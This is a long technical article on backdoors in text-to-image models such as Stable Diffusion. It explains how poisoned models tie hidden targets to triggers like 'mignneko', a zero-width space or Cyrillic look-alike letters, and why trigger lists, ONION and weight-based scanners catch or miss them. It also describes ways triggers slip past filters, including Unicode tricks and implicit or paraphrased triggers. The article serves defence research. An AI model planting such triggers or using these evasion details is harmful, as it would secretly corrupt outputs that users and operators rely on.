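# Filtering prompts for backdoor triggers in text-to-image models, and why trigger lists fail against paraphrase

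## How a text-to-image model reads a prompt, and what a backdoor in one is

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. A backdoor is a hidden rule in the model that adds something an attacker chose in advance to the picture when the prompt contains a certain feature, the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves as its users expect. Much of the research on these backdoors uses Stable Diffusion, a widely used model released in August 2022 that anyone can download and run.

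The simplest protection is a list of known triggers. The operator checks every incoming prompt against the list and refuses any that match. This can work when the trigger is a fixed word or character, but it works badly when the trigger is a meaning, because people can express the same meaning in many different words.

### From prompt to picture

The tutorial *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* follows the prompt "A picture of a puppy." through the software. A tokenizer first converts the text to lower case and splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of 49,408 entries. Each token has a number. "Puppy" is 6829, the full stop is 269, and "a" is 320 both times it occurs. The tokenizer then puts a start marker before the prompt's six tokens and adds 70 copies of an end marker after them to bring the total to 77.

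At this point the software has only numbers that stand for strings, so two prompts that describe the same scene in different words have few numbers in common. The next component, the text encoder, changes that. It looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token, adds a second vector that depends on the token's position, and passes the result through a transformer. A transformer is a network in which the vector for one token takes in information from other tokens. In this encoder, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "puppy" depends on the words before it, and the vector for the first end marker depends on the whole sentence. The output is a table of 77 vectors of 768 numbers each.

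Stable Diffusion uses a ready-made text encoder from CLIP, an earlier system with one network for text and one for images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper on CLIP, describes training the two networks on batches of 32,768 images with their captions. Training pushed the vectors of each image and its own caption together and pushed mismatched pairs apart. Captions that suit the same picture therefore tend to get similar vectors, even when their wording differs. Context matters too. The word "boxer" alone could mean a dog or an athlete, and the paper reports better results on pet photographs when the text added that the thing was a type of pet. A backdoor can attach to a meaning because the parts of the model that draw the picture receive only these vectors, which already carry some of the prompt's sense, and not the user's string.

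The software starts with noise, a 64 by 64 grid with four random numbers in each cell. The grid is a compressed representation of the image. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this approach because working on full-size pixels takes far more computation. A network called the UNet receives the grid and the text vectors and estimates how much of the grid is noise. Software called the scheduler then uses the estimate to compute a slightly cleaner grid. Each round is a denoising step, and Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion with Diffusers* (2022) recommends 50 of them. A decoder then expands the final grid into an image of 512 by 512 pixels.

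At each step, the UNet makes two estimates, one with the vectors of the prompt and one with the vectors of an empty text. The software multiplies the difference by a default of 7.5 and adds the result to the empty-text estimate. This makes the picture follow the prompt more closely but somewhat reduces variety. A separate filter then checks the finished image and replaces it with a black square if it detects sexual or similarly unsuitable content.

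### Where the words meet the image

The prompt enters the UNet through layers that compute cross-attention. Rombach and colleagues give the formula:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Q, the queries, comes from the current noisy image and has one row for each position in the grid. K, the keys, and V, the values, come from the text encoder's output and have one row for each token, so the prompt enters through them. The model computes all three by multiplying its image features or text vectors by learned matrices. Q changes from one step to the next as the picture takes shape, but the text vectors used to compute K and V stay the same throughout.

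The product QKᵀ gives a score for each pair of image position and token, and the score is higher when the position's query matches the token's key more closely. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a query or key, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax then turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose there were only three tokens, "a", "picture" and "puppy", and a position's scores for them were 0, 1 and 3. The weights would be about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. The layer would then mix the three value vectors in those proportions, so "puppy" would have the most influence on that part of the image.

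A cross-attention map lays out the weights for a single token over the grid, showing how strongly each region draws on that token. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022) studied these maps in Imagen, a Google model, and found that the region showing a bear drew on the word "bear". Reusing the maps from one generation with an edited prompt kept the old layout in the new picture. The study also found that the early denoising steps fix the structure of the image. Stable Diffusion has cross-attention layers at several scales, with grids of 64, 32, 16 and 8 cells to a side (*Attend-and-Excite*, 2023), and they run at every step, so researchers who want one map per token have to average. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of backdoor detection, averages over 50 steps.

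Later models vary the design. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes a successor to Stable Diffusion with a second text encoder and a UNet three times as large. A defence that depends on the internals of the original Stable Diffusion therefore needs to be tested again on each new architecture.

### Backdoor, trigger and target

*Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022), the first study of backdoors in the text encoders of these models, describes the general pattern. The model produces predefined content whenever the trigger is in the prompt, and the quality of its other pictures does not drop noticeably. Users would soon abandon a model that gave abnormal results on ordinary prompts, so a backdoor stays hidden only if clean prompts, those without the trigger, give normal results.

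The trigger is the feature of the prompt that activates the backdoor. It can be a single character, a word, a grammatical pattern or a situation that the prompt describes. The target is the image content the backdoor produces, which may replace the whole picture or change only part of it. In one demonstration by Struppek and colleagues, changing one character in a prompt for boats on a lake made the model return pictures of the singer Rick Astley. Zhai, Li and colleagues, in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, list backdoors with much smaller targets, which alter one patch of the image, swap an object or change the style, and leave the rest as the user asked. Smaller targets are harder to detect, both for people and for programs that compare whole images.

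When a user openly asks for forbidden content, a moderation filter can look for the request in the prompt. A prompt that triggers a backdoor may contain no objectionable request, and its author may not even know that it contains a trigger. Struppek and colleagues point out that a dishonest tool for improving prompts could insert one. If the trigger is an ordinary phrase or situation, a user could also plausibly include it by chance. In these cases, refusing the prompt protects the user, and the operator has no reason to treat that person as a suspect.

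### The person who has to decide

Most of this research assumes that someone downloads a model from a public site and uses it without having trained it, and that an attacker has released that model with a backdoor as if it were clean. Attackers have a large opportunity, since Hugging Face, which runs the best-known site for sharing models, counts more than 10,000 image, audio and other generation pipelines compatible with its Diffusers software. Zhai and colleagues describe the victims as unsuspecting deployers with limited computing power. These deployers do not know whether a backdoor exists, let alone what its trigger is, but they have a modest number of ordinary prompts that they can take to be clean.

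Someone who downloads a model cannot inspect its training. The download consists of weights, the millions of numbers that training produced, and no one can read a rule directly from them. The model also comes in separate parts. CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, the public download page of an early Stable Diffusion version, keeps the text encoder, the scheduler and the filter for finished images in separate folders. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker could exploit either the text encoder or the UNet, so checking one does not clear the other. A cautious deployer also has reason to get the image filter from another source, since the filter in a suspect download is no more trustworthy than the rest of it.

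A defence can act at four places, and what the defender holds decides which of them are open.

- **Training data and training.** Whoever trains the model can screen the data or train in a way that keeps the backdoor from forming. This stops the problem at its source, but it requires access that a downloader lacks.
- **Weights.** A defender can search a finished model for triggers and then prune, retrain or edit it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, name the drawbacks: the space of possible triggers is very large, the components interact in complicated ways, and repairs may lower the quality of ordinary pictures.
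- **Prompt.** An input-level defence inspects or changes each prompt at the time of use and leaves the weights alone.
- **Finished image.** A filter can reject nudity or gore whatever caused it. It has no grounds for rejecting a harmless-looking object or style that the user never asked for, unless it also compares the picture with the prompt.

Input-level defences suit people who did not train the model, because they require neither the training data nor a resource-intensive repair. A deployer can put one in front of an existing model, like a firewall. But the backdoor stays in the model, so the defence has to run on every prompt for as long as the model is in use, and any triggered prompt it misses can still activate the backdoor. Zhai and colleagues therefore set two goals for such a defence, accuracy and low computational overhead.

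Defenders also differ in what they can observe. A white-box defender can read the model's internals, including its cross-attention maps, while it generates. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy can do this, at least in principle. Wang and colleagues assume that the defender can also patch the model. A black-box defender sees only prompts and the resulting images, as does a customer who uses a model through a company's API. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024) designed the detector in *UFID* for black-box defenders. More people can use such a detector, but it has to generate images before comparing them, often several for one prompt, whereas a white-box method can sometimes classify a prompt after the first denoising step.

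### How researchers measure attacks and defences

**Attack success rate** is the share of triggered prompts that produce the target. If 180 of 200 do, the rate is 90%. A person or another program has to judge whether each picture contains the target, which is easy for a singer's face but hard for a change in style, so the rate is less exact than it looks. For this reason, Struppek and colleagues consider it poorly suited to image generators and also compare text vectors.

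**Detection rate** is the share of triggered prompts that a defence flags, and **false-alarm rate** is the share of clean prompts it flags. A detector that flags 170 of those 200 triggered prompts and 50 of 1,000 clean ones has a detection rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The other 30 triggered prompts get through, and if the backdoor works on 90% of them, 27 produce the target.

How often a flag is correct depends on both rates and on how rare triggered prompts are. Suppose the same detector runs on a service where one prompt in 1,000 is triggered. Among 100,000 prompts, it catches 85 of the 100 triggered ones but also flags 4,995 clean ones, so only about one flag in 60 is correct. In real use, a low false-alarm rate can therefore matter more than a few extra percentage points of detection.

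The same caution applies to accuracy and the F1 score, two summary figures common in this literature. Accuracy is the share of all prompts, triggered and clean, that the detector labels correctly. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, and is high only when both are high. On the 1,200 test prompts above, the detector has an accuracy of 93% and an F1 score of 81%. On the service, its F1 score falls to about 3%, even though both its rates are unchanged.

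Most detectors give each prompt a suspicion score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate triggered prompts from clean ones without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random clean one. Suppose three triggered prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four clean ones score 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The triggered prompt scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. A detector that guesses gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

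A deployer still has to pick a threshold. In this example, a threshold of 0.65 catches two of the three triggered prompts with no false alarms, while 0.35 catches all three but flags half of the clean ones. Two detectors with the same AUROC can also behave very differently. If a detector scores 90 of 100 triggered prompts above every clean prompt and the other ten below every clean prompt, its AUROC is 90%, and the right threshold catches those 90 with no false alarms. If a detector instead scores every triggered prompt above 90% of the clean prompts and below the other 10%, its AUROC is also 90%, but it can't catch any triggered prompt without flagging that 10% of clean prompts.

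## Filtering prompts against a list of known triggers

Comparing a prompt with a list of stored triggers is simple, and most of the difficulty lies in preparing the text beforehand.

### From typed prompt to decision

The filter normalises the text, splits it into pieces, matches the pieces against the list and acts on any match.

Normalising means converting different encodings of the same text into one. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, allows some text to be encoded in more than one way. The letter é, for example, can be a single character or a plain e followed by a separate accent mark. UnicodeFYI's *Unicode Security Overview* demonstrates that a program treats the two as different until it converts them to a common form. Unicode's NFC form joins letters and accents where it can, and its NFD form separates them. The filter can use either, as long as it applies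 the same form to the trigger list and the prompt.

The filter next replaces look-alike letters. The Latin, Cyrillic and Greek versions of o look identical on screen but have different codes (U+006F, U+043E and U+03BF). Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, replace look-alikes using a dictionary that covers the 52 upper- and lower-case English letters. The filter also deletes invisible characters such as the zero-width space, which marks a possible line break. It can't safely delete all of them, because some change how text displays. The zero-width joiner, for example, combines several emoji into one. Finally, the filter converts everything to lower case, because Stable Diffusion's tokenizer does the same. "Kitty" and "kitty" produce the same tokens, so a case-sensitive filter could block one and let the other through.

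All of this normalisation has to happen before matching. Suppose the list contains "beautiful cat" and the prompt is "a beautiful cat on a sofa", with a Cyrillic а (U+0430) in "cat" instead of the Latin a (U+0061). A filter that matches first misses the phrase because the character codes differ. If the software then normalises the text before generation, it replaces the Cyrillic letter with the Latin one, and the text encoder receives the exact phrase on the list. Normalising before matching lets the filter find the phrase.

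If the trigger is the Cyrillic letter itself, a filter that normalises the prompt first will never match the letter against its list, because it has already replaced it. This does no harm if the model receives the normalised text, which no longer contains the trigger. But if the filter normalises only a working copy and sends the original prompt to the model, the trigger gets through. The model should therefore receive the normalised text, and the filter can log each replacement for the operator.

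*Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), the Unicode Consortium's standard for detecting security problems in text, provides a method for comparing look-alike strings. A program converts each string to a "skeleton", in which characters that look alike become the same character, and then compares the skeletons. A skeleton is useful only for this comparison. The documentation of one implementation on MetaCPAN, a catalogue of Perl software, warns that it is not meant for display, storage or transmission. It would also make a poor prompt, because the standard mapping replaces m with the similar-looking pair rn, so "a farm in summer" would reach the text encoder as "a farrn in surnrner".

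Methods designed for user names need other adjustments as well. The blogger paultendo, in *confusable detection without nfkc*, describes a project that computes the skeleton before changing the case, because the reverse order loses information about which characters look alike. This order makes sense for names, which people judge by eye, but it can make a prompt filter miss a trigger. The standard maps a capital I to the similar-looking small l, so "KITTY" becomes "kltty" and no longer matches "kitty" on the list, even though the tokenizer turns "KITTY" into "kitty". A prompt filter therefore also needs a plain lower-case comparison.

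How a filter splits the prompt determines what counts as a match. A search for "latte" in unsplit text also finds "platter" and "flattened". Splitting at spaces and punctuation prevents this, but punctuation can be part of a trigger, as in "[trigger]" and "* car", both used in published tests. A filter that discards punctuation reduces "* car" to "car" and then blocks every prompt containing that word. The filter can instead split the prompt with the model's own tokenizer and match sequences of tokens. *NaviDet* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that "mignneko", an invented word often used in these tests, then becomes "mign" and "neko", so the filter has to find both in a row.

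The filter matches single words with a dictionary lookup, which barely slows down as the list grows. It matches phrases by comparing each run of consecutive words with the list.

After a match, the filter can block the prompt, remove the matching text and pass the rest to the model, or flag the prompt for a slower check. Removal suits characters and words that carry no meaning. After removing a word, the filter should run the match again, because the deletion may join the two halves of a listed phrase. Flagging suits strings that innocent users often type.

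### Which triggers a list handles well

Researchers tend to test defences on the same small stock of triggers. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) still uses the zero-width space, the Cyrillic o, "beautiful cat", "cool car", "A Object:" and "I like this photo." All of these are string triggers, meaning fixed characters, words or phrases, so a list with the right entries would catch every one. The triggers differ in how much filtering them would affect people who type the same string for their own reasons.

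| Kind of string trigger | Examples from published tests | Suitable response | Cost to innocent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | zero-width space | delete it | almost none |
| Look-alike letter | Cyrillic o, Armenian o, å | replace it | low in English, higher in other languages |
| Invented word | "mignneko", "[trigger]" | block or strip | almost none |
| Whole sentence | "I like this photo." | strip | low |
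| Ordinary phrase | "beautiful cat", "cool car", "latte coffee" | strip one word, or flag | moderate |
| Ordinary word | "kitty", "latte", "coffee", "github" | flag | high |

The zero-width space is the easiest trigger to filter. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) uses it because people can't see it and it has no meaning. For the same reasons, a filter can delete it without changing what the user asked for.

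Look-alike letters take more upkeep. Struppek and colleagues list 17 look-alikes for the letter o alone. Seven come from other scripts, but a scan for non-Latin characters would miss the remaining ten, which are Latin letters with accents or other marks. The list also omits a Korean letter from their own experiments and a letter from the Indian script Oriya that Chew and colleagues test. A service that accepts only English prompts can avoid this upkeep by allowing a fixed set of characters and converting or rejecting all others. A multilingual service can't, because å and á, which Wang and colleagues used as triggers, are everyday letters in Swedish and Spanish.

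People can miss a trigger character when reading a prompt, as Struppek and colleagues note, but software can easily detect and handle such characters, as Chew and colleagues reply. Chew and colleagues' defence cut the success rate of two look-alike triggers from 100% to 0%. The defence also translated, replaced and misspelled words at random, so the result does not isolate the effect of the dictionary. But a look-alike that the dictionary covers never reaches the text encoder, so it cannot activate the backdoor.

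A trigger list works best when the triggers are invented words. Almost nobody types "mignneko" by accident, so an exact match is strong evidence that the trigger was deliberate, and refusing the prompt harms almost no one.

A trigger list works poorly when the triggers are ordinary words. Suppose an operator lists "kitty", "latte", "coffee" and similar words from published tests, and one prompt in 200 contains one of them. On a service with 100,000 prompts a day, the filter blocks 500 of them. If the model has no backdoor tied to these words, all 500 prompts are clean and blocking them has no benefit. If the model does have a backdoor on "coffee", every prompt with that word triggers it. Refusing the prompt spares the user an image they did not ask for, but they still can't get a picture of coffee. Removing the word doesn't help either, because "a cup of coffee on a desk" without "coffee"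 is a different request.

A backdoor triggered by a very common word would activate so often that users would notice, so Zhai and colleagues skip words such as "a" and "on" when they look for triggers. The difficult cases are words rare enough to hide a backdoor but common enough to matter to users.

The survey *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a backdoor whose trigger is a noun together with a verb or an adjective. Such a combination appears in fewer clean prompts than either of its words. According to Zhai and colleagues' *NaviDet* study, backdoors with several trigger words usually require all of them at once, so that ordinary prompts keep working. A filter can therefore delete one of the words instead of refusing the prompt. Deleting "beautiful" from "beautiful cat" breaks up the trigger and still gives the user a cat, though the user may have wanted the adjective.

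A sentence such as "I like this photo." rarely appears in a clean prompt, and deleting it removes little that the model could draw. But the model may have learned to respond to more than the exact string on the list. With this trigger, Zhai and colleagues found that the target also appeared for 7% of clean prompts. Similarly, in the 2023 study, one version of the model produced the target when the prompt contained only some of the words in the trigger "I love diffusion". A list containing only the full phrase would miss those prompts.

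Struppek and colleagues briefly discuss filtering as one possible countermeasure. They accept that an automatic scan for non-Latin characters could find look-alike letters, but they expect it to miss other triggers, such as emoji and acronyms. An acronym can escape the scan because it can consist entirely of ordinary Latin letters. Whether the scan catches emoji depends on how it works. Unicode classes most emoji with digits and punctuation, as characters common to all scripts, so a scan for letters from foreign scripts would miss them. An operator could ban all emoji, though this would inconvenience users who like them, but could catch an acronym only with a list that includes it.

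Struppek and colleagues also suggested defences that don't examine the prompt. If developers filter the training data so well that the model can't draw a certain thing, a backdoor with that thing as its target fails, but filtering a large dataset without human supervision is hard. They also thought detectors that read a model's internal activations were promising. They left open whether defences from language models would work on image prompts, and other researchers have since tried one of them.

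### Screening for odd words without a list

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, designed a filter that needs no list of known triggers. It was made for text classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews. At the time, most backdoors in these programs used a trigger that the attacker inserted into otherwise normal text. Qi and colleagues reasoned that an inserted word usually doesn't fit its surroundings, so the text reads more naturally without it.

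They measure naturalness by perplexity. The language model GPT-2 estimates how probable each word is given the words before it, and perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities. If each word in a three-word text has a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. If one of the three has a probability of one in 10,000, the perplexity rises to 100. A single odd word can therefore raise perplexity a lot, especially in a short text.

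ONION computes the perplexity of the whole text, $p_0$, then deletes each word in turn and computes the perplexity of what remains, $p_i$. The suspicion score of word $i$ is

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

A large positive score means that the text became much more natural without the word, as with "cf" in Qi and colleagues' example "I really love cf this 3D movie". ONION drops every word whose score exceeds a threshold $t_s$ and passes the rest to the classifier. Qi and colleagues set $t_s$ as low as they could without hurting the classifier's accuracy on normal texts.

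Across three datasets, ONION lowered the attack success rate by up to 56 percentage points on average and accuracy on normal texts by only about one point. In a test with film reviews and rare-word triggers, it found about 76% of the trigger words, but only 56% of the words it removed from triggered texts were triggers. It also removed an average of 0.63 words from each clean text. In one review, it deleted the trigger "mn" along with the harmless word "screen". These extra deletions had little effect on the classifier's accuracy because a review usually stays positive or negative when it loses a word.

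ONION also depends on the trigger being out of place. On the same film reviews and with the same classifier, it lowered the success rate by 62 points for rare-word triggers but by only 24 for an inserted sentence. The words of a sentence fit together, so deleting any one of them may make the text less natural. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023), a study of models that turn one text into another, reports that ONION missed most of the triggers because they left the grammatical structure of the sentence intact.

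Zhai, Pu and colleagues tested ONION on image prompts in their 2023 study. The trigger was the zero-width space, and the target was a small landscape picture in the upper left corner of the image. They measured image quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores being better.

| Setting | Attack success rate | FID on clean prompts |
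|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.8% | 13.00 |
| ONION, mild | 82.2% | 14.56 |
| ONION, medium | 65.7% | 17.69 |
| ONION, strict | 17.8% | 18.86 |

At the strict setting, ONION stopped most attacks, but FID was 45% higher than without the defence. At the mild setting, FID was still 12% higher, and the backdoor worked on more than 80% of prompts. Zhai and colleagues concluded that ONION can't stop the backdoor while keeping the model useful.

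An image model is designed to draw what the prompt describes, so if ONION deletes "screen" from a prompt, the screen may disappear from the picture. In Qi and colleagues' tests, most of the normal words that ONION removed were rare. In an image prompt, the rare word is often the subject, such as a zeppelin, or the name of an artist whose style the user wants. Many prompts are also strings of keywords rather than sentences. The samples that Struppek and colleagues took from a prompt-sharing site include "octane render" and "trending on artstation", and a language model trained on ordinary prose is likely to assign a low probability to much of this text.

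An operator could avoid the loss of quality by using the suspicion scores only to flag prompts, not to edit them, but false alarms would then be a problem. ONION removed at least one word from 29% of the clean film reviews. If the rate were similar for prompts, the filter would flag more than a quarter of clean prompts.

The 2025 *NaviDet* study also calls ONION ineffective for image prompts, but it cites the 2023 experiment, so the claim is based on one test with a single trigger and target. That trigger was also an odd choice for judging prompt filters in general, because deleting zero-width spaces during normalisation would have removed it from every prompt without affecting image quality.

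### What a list offers and what it needs

A list is faster and more predictable than ONION, which has to run a language model once on the full prompt and once more for every word in it. A list needs only some text clean-up and a few dozen lookups, which take a tiny fraction of a second. By comparison, generating one image took Wang and colleagues about 14 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Because the list is checked before generation starts, a blocked prompt uses almost no computing time. Defenders without access to the model's internals can use a list too. The software also keeps working if the operator switches to a model of a different design, though the new model may have other triggers and its tokenizer may treat case or accents differently.

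Every decision also has a clear reason. The operator can tell a user which word caused the refusal, and the user can rephrase the prompt. If an entry causes too many complaints, the operator can look up why it is there and remove it or make it flag prompts instead of blocking them. A detector that gives a prompt a suspicion score, such as 0.73, provides much less information for explaining or correcting a decision.

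A trigger list requires the operator to know the exact trigger in advance, and someone who has just downloaded a model does not. Copying triggers from research papers offers little protection, because researchers chose "mignneko" and "beautiful cat" for their experiments and a real attacker has no reason to reuse either. The operator also cannot list every possible trigger, because any token may carry a backdoor, as Wang and colleagues point out, and a list of all tokens would block every prompt. Useful entries have to come from a warning about the particular model, a triggered prompt that someone has already caught, or a search of the model itself.

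A list also works only if the trigger is a string, because an implicit trigger has no fixed text to match. Li and colleagues report in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* that even existing defences that inspect prompts without a list become much less effective when the trigger is implicit.

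## Searching a model for triggers to put on the list

An operator who has no warning about a model can search it for triggers before anyone uses it, by entering candidate words and checking the images it generates. Once a suspicious prompt arrives, the operator can search only that prompt, which is far less work.

### Trying every token

A direct way to search for triggers is to put each token of the vocabulary into a prompt, generate an image and check whether it is abnormal. CLIP's vocabulary has 49,408 tokens, and Wang and colleagues measured 14.031 seconds per image on one graphics card, so the search takes 49,408 × 14.031 ≈ 693,000 seconds, or about eight days. They call it infeasible to analyse every token individually, but eight days is possible, though slow, for a single check of a model that will run for months. The search becomes impractical for longer triggers, because each extra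 token multiplies the work by 49,408.

| Length of trigger | Candidates | Time on one card | Time on 1,000 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 49,408 | 8 days | 12 minutes |
| Two tokens, in order | 2.44 billion | 1,085 years | 13 months |
| Three tokens, in order | 121 trillion | 54 million years | 54,000 years |

A search of single tokens can also miss invented words. For example, "mignneko" is two tokens, so the search finds it only if one of them activates the backdoor alone.

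Faster cards, more cards or a quicker test would each divide the search time by a fixed factor. Zhai and colleagues found that triggers disturb the network most in the earliest denoising steps, so a searcher might run one step instead of 50 and examine the network's activity rather than a finished picture. If each test took a fiftieth of the time, one card could test all the single tokens in about four hours, but the ordered pairs would still take 22 years.

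A searcher can also guess the form of the trigger, such as an adjective followed by a noun. Combining 2,000 common adjectives with 5,000 common nouns gives ten million phrases, and 100 graphics cards could generate images for all of them in 16 days. That search would find the trigger "beautiful cat" but would miss "I like this photo" because it doesn't have that form.

### Recognising an abnormal image

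The searcher doesn't know the backdoor's target, so a program can't just check every picture for a particular image, such as Rick Astley's face. Many tokens also have no correct picture to compare the output with. Even a clean model may draw something odd when given "mignneko".

A clean copy of the base model can serve as a reference. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to examine LoRAs, small files of weight changes loaded on top of a base model to add a character or a style. Its method, SCOPE, looks for subjects that a LoRA's creator did not disclose. SCOPE generates five images from each shortlisted prompt with the LoRA and five without it, starting from the same random noise. The LoRA's images should resemble each other at least as much as the base model's do, because training on one subject makes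 the output more uniform.

Similarity alone among a prompt's pictures is weak evidence of a backdoor, since a clean model also draws a famous building in much the same way every time. SCOPE therefore favours prompts whose pictures differ from the base model's. Training on one subject can also accidentally change how a model draws others, so SCOPE gives extra weight to pictures that recur across several prompts. The recurrence check mattered most of the three image checks in Qiu and colleagues' tests.

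Generating ten images per candidate would lengthen the single-token scan from eight days to 80. The comparison also requires a base model that the searcher trusts, and a score for whole images may barely change if the backdoor's target alters only one small patch. If the test wrongly flags 1% of harmless tokens, a scan of the vocabulary produces about 494 false alarms, far too many to copy onto a trigger list.

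### Scoring tokens from the weights

Generating images takes most of the time in a trigger search, and two 2026 methods for LoRAs skip most or all of that step. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) scans the full vocabulary without generating any images. LoRAs are an important case because they made up more than 70% of 10,000 image-generation checkpoints in a Hugging Face count cited by Liu and Zhang.

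TokenScanner exploits a side effect of training. Every training example that contains the trigger pushes the LoRA's weight changes, ΔW, in a direction related to the trigger's vector. Over many examples these pushes add up, while the influence of the surrounding words largely averages out. Multiplying ΔW by the trigger's vector should then give a larger result than multiplying it by the vector of an unrelated token. Liu and Zhang score each token $w$ as

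$$S(w)=\text{median}\left(\lVert \Delta W_K\,h(w)\rVert\;\lVert \Delta W_V\,h(w)\rVert\right)$$

where $h(w)$ is the token's vector from the text encoder, and ΔW_K and ΔW_V are the changes to the matrices that produce the keys and values in cross-attention. The median runs over the cross-attention layers and four short templates, such as "a photo of" followed by the token. If the LoRA also changes the text encoder, TokenScanner measures how far each token's vector has moved. A scan takes 0.4 seconds for the UNet alone and 3.4 seconds with the text encoder, not counting the time to load the model and prepare a cache.

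Every LoRA has a highest-scoring token, so a ranking by itself can't show that a backdoor exists. TokenScanner divides the sum of the top five UNet scores by the sum of the top 20 to measure how concentrated the scores are. For the text encoder, it uses the largest movement. It compares the results with those of 200 LoRAs presumed clean and flags a LoRA that ranks in roughly the top tenth.

Liu and Zhang tested 840 LoRAs with backdoors and 840 popular public ones presumed clean. TokenScanner flagged 96.6% of the backdoored LoRAs and 11% of the popular ones. It ranked a token from the trigger first for 89.4% of the backdoored LoRAs and in the top five for 99.4%. If one LoRA in 100 had a backdoor, only about one flag in 12 would be correct at these rates. But the ranking makes a flag quick to check, since generating ten images for each of the top five tokens takes 12 minutes at Wang and colleagues'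 speed.

The 99.4% figure overstates how well the scan recovers longer triggers, because finding any one of their tokens counts as a success. If the scan finds only "car" from the trigger "cool car", the operator has a clue, but "car" alone would be a poor list entry. The scan also finds neighbours of the trigger. When the trigger is "fashion", for example, "fashionable" may score highly too. Liu and Zhang found that most such neighbours and fragments can activate the backdoor themselves, so a list should include them, although there can be many. In a test on newer model designs, the trigger "pass=9071" raised the scores of more than 900 tokens, and TokenScanner's detection worsened until Liu and Zhang widened the group of top tokens from five to 1,000.

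The same idea could extend to complete models. A defender who has the clean base model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's to get ΔW, as Liu and Zhang do in a related detector for incoming prompts.

SCOPE also starts from the weights. It scores words and phrases by how closely they align with the strongest directions in the LoRA's weight changes, then combines and mutates the best ones over 100 rounds and generates images only for a shortlist. When Qiu and colleagues replaced this search with random candidates, the distance between the discovered images and the hidden subject rose from 0.114 to 0.393, above the maximum of 0.3 that they counted as a match. The search was also less accurate when they replaced readable trigger names with meaningless strings, which raised the average distance from 0.129 to 0.252.

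SCOPE is less useful for compiling a trigger list. It outputs a jumble of words and fragments that makes the LoRA generate the hidden subject, and the exact trigger may not be among them. It also looks for the LoRA's main subject, which may well be watercolour in a backdoored LoRA that also adds the advertised watercolour style. SCOPE currently searches only plain English characters, so it can't try a Cyrillic o or a zero-width space. Qiu and colleagues warn that finding nothing does not show that a LoRA is harmless.

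### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion searches for triggers by optimisation instead of trial and error. A program starts with an arbitrary candidate, measures how close its effect is to a trigger's, and adjusts it to bring the effect closer. *T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) presents a version for text classifiers. In one of its examples, a classifier labels a scathing film review as negative, but labels it as positive when the trigger "screenplay" is added.

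T-Miner trains a generator network against the suspect classifier. Given nonsense text that the classifier puts in one class, the generator learns to add words that move the text to another class while leaving most of it unchanged. T-Miner keeps the added words that change the class of most texts. Clean classifiers also have words that can change the class of almost any text, so T-Miner reports a backdoor only if some of the remaining words are also outliers in the classifier's internal representation.

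In tests on 1,100 classifiers, T-Miner distinguished clean ones from backdoored ones with 98.75% accuracy, but it often recovered only part of the trigger phrase. Azizi and colleagues suggest using the recovered words to identify and block people who send them.

Optimising text is awkward because there are no intermediate values between words. Zheng and Fang (2026) point out in *Beyond the Prompt* that token numbers reflect how the tokenizer was built, so neighbouring numbers usually belong to unrelated words and a search can't improve a candidate by small steps. PICCOLO, a 2022 method for text classifiers, avoids this problem by giving each word a probability of belonging to the trigger and adjusting the probabilities gradually.

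A searcher can test each of a classifier's few classes as the possible target, but an image model's target could be any object, style or patch. The search is also harder because an image model is divided into several components, a difficulty Zhai and colleagues cite too. To find out which change of wording would bring the picture closer to some target, an optimiser has to trace the effect back through the denoising steps and the text encoder. Inversion has worked better on another kind of backdoor in diffusion models, whose trigger is a pattern in the starting noise. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) recovers such patterns by following how the model removes a little of the trigger at each step. Noise consists of continuous numbers, so the optimiser can adjust it smoothly, but the method does not carry over to words.

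Zheng and Fang search for the backdoor's target instead of the trigger. Their method, EmbGA, takes a prompt and the images generated from it, and looks for words that describe what the images show but the prompt omits. If "President is writing a speech for the nation" keeps producing a president in a red tie, the search should find something like "red tie". EmbGA blends the vectors of promising tokens, replaces each blend with the nearest real token, and uses CLIP to score how well the prompt plus the new words matches the images.

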